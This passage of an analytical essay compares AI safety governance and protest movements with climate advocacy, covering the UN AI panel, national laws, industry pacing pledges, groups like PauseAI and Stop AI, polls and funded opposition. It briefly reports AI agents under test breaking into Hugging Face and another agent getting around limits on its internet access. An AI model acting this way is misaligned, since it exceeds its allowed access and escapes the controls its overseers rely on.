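Little of what followed in Geneva dealt with the panel's main warning. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes a new commission of heads of state, UN leaders and technology executives. The commission aims to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but has no power to regulate. Academics and civil society groups complained that it excluded them. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". The panel's next annual report is due before a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

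### How the design differs from the IPCC's

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members, but do not approve the text |
| Frequency | Full assessment every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
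| Evidence | Mostly public measurements and research | Research, plus what companies disclose | Research, plus what companies disclose |
| Expert agreement | Almost complete on the cause of warming | Divided on the gravest risks | "Broad consensus", with many open questions |

The UN panel had "full discretion" over its report, so no delegation could weaken the passage on loss of control, and the panel finished in about three months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. The report carries a disclaimer that it represents no government's views. But ministers can more easily ignore a report that their officials never approved. The panel falls somewhere between Villach and the IPCC, since governments asked for the advice and chose the advisers but never accepted the findings.

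This matters most for the United States, where companies have built many of the leading models. In February 2026 the country voted against appointing the panel's members, joined only by Paraguay. The Reagan administration had backed the IPCC partly because an intergovernmental body gave the US government some control over the science, but the Trump administration had no comparable control over the AI panel. Chinese institutions have been friendlier to the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers, calls for a global system centred on the UN.

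A yearly report is frequent by the IPCC's standards but may still be too slow for AI. By the UN AI panel's figures, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update to a risk estimate, regardless of schedule. A much more capable model or a new kind of attack would qualify. The UN panel could issue its short briefs in response to such evidence, if it can produce them quickly.

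Access to data is a harder problem. Climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company. Exxon's private forecasts were no more accurate than independent ones, so outsiders lost little by not seeing them. AI companies, by contrast, own the systems researchers need to study. The UN panel found that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. One promising method looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot examine without the company's permission.

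Participants in Jackson's workshop suggested sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it, but none of their proposals would require companies to disclose anything. Their model was NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents, which airlines trust more than they trust their regulator.

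### How far AI experts agree

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but LeCun has dismissed such fears. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, found similar disagreement. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. The field had not reached a consensus, but it is remarkable that so many researchers saw this much risk in their own work.

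Climate scientists also had a specific quantity to agree on, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their estimate of it had changed little since 1979, and they could compare their models with past temperatures. AI has no equivalent quantity. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check a model of catastrophic risk against catastrophes that have not happened. Their participants preferred to compare several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. A government can still use models that give different estimates of the size of a risk if they produce the same ranking of remedies.

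Bommasani thinks AI policy has bodies that collect evidence but none that forms a consensus. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best available summary of existing research, but thinks its authors already have enough to do. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to form that consensus by copying parts of the IPCC's method. Researchers would debate a question until they agreed, without voting, and describe any remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, so it could claim to speak for the field.

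The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though Bommasani believes rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. The proposal's bigger weakness is that it gives governments no part. For the same reason, officials in Washington had rejected the Villach statement as grounds for a treaty. Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN panel existed and doubted in a footnote that the panel would survive American opposition.

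Involving governments has its own drawback. The workshop participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI but thought the original had yielded to governments that wanted cautious estimates, and had understated how fast the climate would change. The IPCC's early record shows more evidence of yielding to governments in the wording of its summaries than in its main estimates. An AI panel would also face pressure from developers, who would control much of the data.

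There are also several competing reports. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) lists the Safety Report, a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore and a planned report from the global South, and calls for closer links between them. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with industry members. A government that wants an excuse to delay could quote one report against another, which was harder to do on climate once the IPCC had become the accepted authority.

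Still, governments can sign a treaty before experts fully agree. They signed the climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate.

### What insiders won, and what lasted

Advocates who worked with officials got results within months of the first warnings, though the results varied in strength.

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
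| American executive order, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| British and American testing institutes, November 2023 | Both survive under new names |
| Safety commitments by 16 developers in Seoul, May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | Binding, with some parts delayed |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Binding from January 2027 |
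| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary |

The executive order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Biden issued it without a vote in Congress, so his successor could revoke it on his first day in office. Campaigners against the Keystone XL pipeline had already seen a new president reverse a decision they had won.

The testing institutes lasted longer, partly because they changed their stated purpose. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Finlay considers the network one of the most tangible results of the summits.

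The EU's law, the strongest of these measures, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But even the rules on powerful models depend on methods that do not fully exist. Jackson and colleagues note that the law's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what that means. Governments under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, had a common method for counting emissions.

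California requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so these gains are not secure either.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. One of the UN panel's complaints was that companies define their own risk limits and nobody else verifies them. Outside auditors would address that complaint if they see enough and can publish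 what they find. The American climate plan of 1993 was also voluntary, and industry had lobbied for it for that reason.

### Company heads ask for a slower pace

Fossil-fuel companies had responded to the early climate warnings by joining the Global Climate Coalition. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked his own industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, coordinate how fast they advance and support international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model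 over safety concerns, ETV Bharat (2026) reported.

Employees also spoke out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, current and former staff of AI companies took their concerns to the New York City Council, according to the Texas television station KSAT (2026).

The timing suggests that recent accidents had frightened them. In July, ten days after the UN panel published its report, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. It paused more in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, then shelved a planned release (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety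 tests, WSJ reports*). These decisions cost OpenAI money, so they are stronger evidence of its concern than a signature would be.

Competition also gives companies a reason to want a slowdown that applies to everyone. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Many scholars saw the same collective-action problem in climate policy, and it seems to fit here. A coal company loses from any effective limit on emissions, whereas an AI company could keep its market under a limit that bound its rivals equally. It might also gain from one, since a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead.

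The nearest climate precedent is USCAP, whose company heads helped write the American climate bill while some of their trade associations lobbied against it. AI companies' positions on regulation are similarly mixed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. A year later OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because national rules could replace the state laws that the fund opposes.

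USCAP's members had a president who wanted a law. Trump, by contrast, said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on the day he signed the accord he vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

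## AI protest and the case for and against the climate comparison

AI protests are far smaller than climate protests. The largest have drawn a few hundred people, or about a thousand by one count, whereas organisers claimed 7.6 million for the climate strikes of September 2019. But climate activists helped to found several of the AI groups, and both supporters and critics of a mass movement for AI safety cite the climate movement's record.

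### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of these protest groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, taking the idea from that year's open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs. Its members want a temporary halt to training the most powerful general-purpose systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the work on AI safety.) PauseAI now has branches in 17 countries, which hold marches and hand out leaflets. It forbids members to break the law.

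Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them organise illegal protests. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the group's approach with Extinction Rebellion's. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and that September Reichstadter was one of three people on hunger strike outside AI companies. Stop AI's supporters have also heckled people who work on AI safety, including at an event with Yoshua Bengio.

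Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race, also went on hunger strike in 2025, after deciding that a one-day PauseAI protest was too easy to ignore. At its marches in March and July 2026, the group demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly promise to pause development if all the others credibly did the same, according to its website as quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). A company that made this promise would not have to pause until its rivals joined in. In September the marchers also wanted San Francisco to declare an AI emergency and governments to agree a treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). By November they were asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to ban superintelligence, AI that would surpass human abilities, as La Nación's *Manifestantes piden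 a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports.

Pull the Plug has the closest links to climate protest. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Extinction Rebellion had demanded a similar assembly on climate policy. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, some of them from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. These details come from *Pull the plug*, a news feature from October 2026 copied on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva.

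Its members disrupt industry events. A few unfurled a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and another climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Like the small climate groups of 2022, they can get attention without a crowd. But they also risk prosecution for the offences that Parliament created in response to those groups, a risk Extinction Rebellion did not face in 2018.

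Other climate campaigners have taken up the issue. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* records that members of the Sunrise Movement protested outside the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly over the energy that AI data centres use. In August 2026 several climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable, an American group that wants Congress to regulate AI. Its first national walkout, on 20 October, took place in 50 cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*.

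### Turnout and sign-ups

Two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to the group's director, Joseph Miller (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The table gives the published counts for the main protests since then in London and San Francisco.

| Date | City | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | San Francisco | Stop AI | Three arrests, no crowd count |
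| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day, or "thousands" |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A few dozen to about 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200, or about 400 |
| 15 September 2026 | London | PauseAI | No count |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
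| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |

The counts for 28 February differ most. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 includes people at a discussion held afterwards. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), but no other source supports that figure.

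Financial Express puts attendance at the July march at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a local report, gives only "hundreds". The September figure of two dozen comes from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). For the November march to Downing Street, News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "hundreds", while Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* cites the Russian agency TASS for a figure of about 1,000.

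London crowds have therefore grown from dozens to hundreds in just over a year, but San Francisco's have not grown since July. The September and October protests there fell on working days, which must have kept some people away, but the November march was on a Saturday and still drew fewer people than the one in July. Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities that day, with around 100 people in Paris, so it had spread even though its San Francisco crowd had shrunk.

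Sign-ups rose much faster than turnout. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the number of people volunteering for PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week. According to Formosa Deportiva, 681 people volunteered in the week in September that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Foot reports that "tens of thousands" signed up to the British campaign within days, but they probably only gave their names as supporters and didn't offer to do any work. If so, very few of them came to Downing Street in November.

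### Violence in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from an activist. Stop AI said one of its senior members had renounced non-violence and allegedly assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had never worked with Stop AI, although the same man had helped organise a PauseAI protest in 2024.

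On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of AI executives' names and home addresses in his backpack. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

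That month an attacker also shot at the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August for peacefully blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and is thought to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

One critic quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) thinks apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He has since said that violence is likely to become more common if the public's demands for a say over AI go unmet.

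Transformer makes a similar argument from climate history. Climate activists have told people for decades that their survival is at stake, and this has not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives, perhaps because campaigning gives angry people something else to do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the two causes differ in relevant ways. Coxon warned of deaths within a few years, and frightened people can blame a handful of famous AI company heads. The anger also isn't limited to people who fear extinction. After the attack on Altman's house, many social media users with no apparent interest in AI safety made jokes in support of the suspect.

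### The case for a mass movement

Social Change Lab, the research group that surveyed Britons about Just Stop Oil, thinks AI safety has relied too heavily on experts talking to officials. A movement could put pressure on companies and politicians that experts cannot. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, the group lists what a movement needs:

- a shared grievance
- a trigger event
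- leaders with a compelling story
- money and networks
- politicians who are open to change

When the group wrote this list, it thought that most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it and that no trigger had occurred. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided a trigger, but the movement still has no leader as well known as Greta Thunberg.

The writer Erik Hoel recommended the climate movement as a model in 2023. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he argued that nobody in 1970 needed a foolproof plan to solve climate change, and that the right response was activism, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". The date weakens his example, because most environmental groups had still not taken up climate change by 1980. His broader point is more persuasive, because climate campaigners did get governments to act before anyone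 had a complete plan, and governments worked out many of the details later.

Felix de Simone, an organiser in PauseAI's American branch who used to work in environmental policy, says climate campaigners learned from Exxon never to trust companies or let them control the story. He thinks some AI safety advocates still divide companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race. The comparison with Exxon is imperfect, because Exxon's advertisements cast doubt on the danger of climate change, while several AI companies publicly warn of the danger of AI. But a company that admits the danger may still fail to act on it. Anthropic, for example, has dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

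Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report, credits the climate movement's success to its variety. Some groups changed how the public thought, while others lobbied for particular laws, bought shares in energy companies to influence them or campaigned for green candidates. She says this variety worked because the groups all wanted to limit warming. AI campaigners have no common goal. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI scripts, villagers are fighting data centres, and researchers worry about losing control of superintelligence. Rogers suggests that the groups meet regularly until they find an aim they share.

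### The case against

In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He wants AI safety to succeed by other means.

His first concern is that the right demands keep changing. A movement needs a simple demand that it can repeat for years, and supporters often see a change as betrayal. AI develops too quickly for one demand to stay relevant that long. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, their demand would be useless today. The public also cannot see whether the danger is falling. Road-safety campaigners can use death counts to guide them as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether a law has prevented extinction.

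The groups' record suggests this is less of a problem than Leicht feared. Since 2023, PauseAI has asked for a pause on whatever systems are most powerful at the time, so better models don't make the demand obsolete. Within eight months, Stop the AI Race went from asking companies for promises to asking for a treaty, with no public split. But these groups are small and have few factions. A treaty would also have to define what it banned, and the same problem would return when negotiators chose the definition.

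He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies, and a movement that needs their support will come to campaign mainly on their concerns. Politicians could then satisfy the public with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, similarly fears that passionate allies with a poor grasp of the facts would overwhelm the safety campaigners. He gives the example of data centres' water use, which the two groups cannot agree on.

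The February march in London fits this prediction. One speaker, a campaigner who had beaten Apple in a competition case, hardly mentioned AI, and marchers often brought up data centres and water. Climate groups have had the same trouble, most visibly when Fridays for Future split over Gaza.

Supporters of a coalition reply that campaigners on extinction risk have little to lose. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass some AI legislation regardless, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape it. He thinks campaigns about jobs and surveillance draw bigger crowds and target the same problem, a few unaccountable companies. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about AI, calls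 these issues "side roads" to the same destination. Rogers thinks experts underestimate how much the public can understand.

The coalition's supporters have the better argument about turnout, since a march about extinction risk alone would probably have been smaller. But they have not shown that a law written for the coalition would reduce that risk. If a town blocks a data centre, for instance, the company can build it elsewhere and train the same model.

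Leicht's third argument is that activists lose credibility with politicians if wealthy donors recruited them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks the public's opposition counted because politicians believed it was spontaneous. A senator does not care much about the votes of 5,000 activists, but may treat the activists as a sign of what millions of other people think, which they no longer are if donors recruited them.

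Pull the Plug's anonymous funder gives opponents this opening. Groups can avoid most of the problem by naming their donors. Donors also did not cause the surge in volunteers after Coxon's warning. It is harder to judge how much politicians care. Supporters of movement-building told Leicht that votes count no matter who organised them, but neither side offers evidence beyond examples.

Lastly, he accepts that a radical flank of disruptive groups can help moderate ones, but only if the public can tell them apart. He doubts it could do so in AI safety, where many organisations share the same few funders. The surveys on climate blockades are consistent with this, since a named moderate group gained support in Britain while the movement as a whole lost support in Germany. PauseAI and Stop AI have confusingly similar names, and Fortune introduced both to its readers in a single article after the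 attack on Altman's house.

PauseAI's leaders largely agree with Leicht about tactics. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects AI companies to use it to portray campaigners as criminals. Trazzi thinks pressure on a company has to be annoying and continue day after day. Rogers points to Insulate Britain, whose unpopular roadblocks, according to her organisation, drew attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win changes.

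Leicht recommends narrow groups rather than a broad movement, with each group speaking for particular people, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. A mistake by one such group does less damage to the others.

But his advice was for people deciding whether to build a movement, and in 2026 one began to form before they had decided. Volunteers now join after each alarming story, and AI safety organisations still have to decide how closely to work with them.

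### Reports, protests and the failure of insiders

The comparison with climate assumes a sequence in which experts issue reports, insiders fail to turn them into law, some event sets off mass protest, and opponents and political parties respond. AI safety matches some of these steps but not others.

Expert assessments of climate change came long before mass protest. The IPCC completed its first assessment in 1990, and the school strikes began 28 years later. PauseAI was protesting before the first international report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. It held protests in seven places in six countries on 21 October 2023, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) announced another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where governments were meeting. The contrast with climate is limited, however, because experts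 had already warned about AI in a letter that many AI researchers signed and from which PauseAI took its central idea. There has also been no mass protest about AI yet.

Insider failure did not create the AI protest groups either. PauseAI began before President Biden had signed his executive order on AI and before the EU had passed its AI Act, when insiders had had little time to fail. Insider failure does help to explain the groups' growth since 2025. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, and Leicht noted that year that some advocates had turned to building a movement because they thought working with elites was no longer succeeding. Trazzi complained in September 2026 that even company heads had asked Washington for regulation and been refused.

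Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares resemble Bill McKibben, who turned to organising after two decades of writing books for leaders who did not act. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and for years they considered persuading the public a distraction. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience, and Soares spoke at rallies in 2026. Their institute still pursues diplomacy, and in May it published a draft treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

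AI matches the climate pattern only in part, because its insiders have not suffered one clear defeat like the failure of the 2010 climate bill. They have won binding laws in the EU, California and New York. On 1 December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged world leaders to agree global safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He spoke ten days after the march to Downing Street, which may have encouraged him, but Britain also needs proposals for the G20 summit it will host in 2027.

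### What set off the growth

The school strikes grew quickly after the IPCC's 2018 report, with Thunberg as their best-known speaker. No single disaster set them off. AI has had both an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning from an insider, Coxon. PauseAI's figures suggest that the warning recruited more people. The group gained about 50 extra volunteers a week after the attack, and nearly 600 more than that in the week Coxon resigned. People may find it easier to respond to a frightened researcher than to a technical report about software agents. But the attack had already made his warning more believable, so the two effects are hard to separate. Protesters at the November march in London mostly talked to reporters about extinction, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Their focus on extinction also suggests that the warning had reached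 them.

AI protest matches the climate pattern for recruitment but not yet for crowds. Thunberg's strike grew from one person to about 1.6 million in seven months. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Stop the AI Race had held its biggest San Francisco march five days earlier, and its later marches there have been smaller.

The campaign against genetically modified crops may be a closer precedent than climate advocacy. *Go Mobilize*, an early essay on protests for an AI pause, argues that although the protests against the crops were small, trigger events quickly turned European opinion against them and helped bring in stricter rules. AI protests have likewise received more coverage than their size would suggest. The essay named a lack of political allies as the main obstacle, which has eased since politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders took up the cause.

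### Polls and parties

Most people in Britain and the United States want AI regulated. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 72% of Britons would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws to govern it, up from 62% in its previous survey. Gallup reported the same year that 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety even if they slowed development. An NBC News poll from early 2026 found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2023 British poll by YouGov for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for limits on AI, 60% supported a worldwide ban on AI smarter than people.

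None of these polls shows how many people would change their vote over AI. The Ada Lovelace question is about what would reassure people, not what they would give up. Concern about the climate was also high in 2007, but the American climate bill still failed three years later.

The American parties have not clearly divided over AI. Pew found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn both opposed the ban on state AI laws. De Simone says PauseAI must avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that developed over climate change.

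The climate record gives him reason to worry. Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on global warming in the late 1990s but were far apart about a decade later. Similar conditions are developing for AI. Trump has asked companies to police themselves, while Sanders is among the industry's best-known critics. According to Africanews' *US* (2026), Anthropic can expect tougher scrutiny from the Democratic-led Congress that takes office next year. Irreplaceable and the Sunrise Movement recruit mainly on the left. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican voters reacted against prominent Democrats who spoke about the climate. The same could happen if Democrats become the main voice for AI safety, though it is too early to tell.

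### Opponents with money

The closest parallel between AI and climate is that a funded opposition formed before any mass protest. The Global Climate Coalition formed a year after James Hansen's testimony to the Senate. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, began in August 2025, about two years after the statement on extinction risk. Its backers include Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, and it supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes those who don't.

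By spring 2026 Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. The Global Climate Coalition's recorded spending was $8.3 million over eight years. Even allowing for American prices having roughly doubled since then, Leading the Future had reported raising more than four times that amount in under a year. This compares only one organisation from each debate, and the climate coalition's allies spent millions more on advertising. The coalition mostly lobbied politicians already in office, while Leading the Future tries to influence who gets elected.

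AI companies are more divided than the fossil-fuel industry was in 1989. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace of development. Climate campaigners in the 1990s had no large oil company helping to elect supporters of emissions limits. But the division also means that AI campaigners can't treat the industry as a single opponent the way the divestment campaign did.

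### How much time there is

AI differs most from climate in its timescale. Thirty years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the first school strikes. In that time, advocates agreed on the science, lost fights over a treaty and a climate bill, and learned how to organise. Only three and a half years have passed since the statement on AI extinction risk, and many protesters expect superintelligence within a few years.

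*One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a hopeful scenario in which the size of the group's protests doubles every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to respond. Starting from the 300 marchers of February 2026, that would take:

months needed = 7 × log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) ≈ 82

The march would take place around the end of 2032. The scenario has held up so far. It predicts about 730 people for November 2026, and the counts ranged from "hundreds" to about 1,000. But a commenter on the post doubted that this growth was fast enough. He cited a forecast that AI will outperform the best human experts by February 2029, when the same growth rate would produce a march of only about 10,600 people.

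The school strikes showed that a movement need not grow at a steady rate. But the strikers started with thirty years of agreed science and a temperature goal that governments had already accepted. Joseph Miller prefers to compare his campaign with the one against the British slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly even though the trade was deeply embedded in the economy. That campaign still took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to get Parliament to ban the trade, and about 30 more to end slavery itself.
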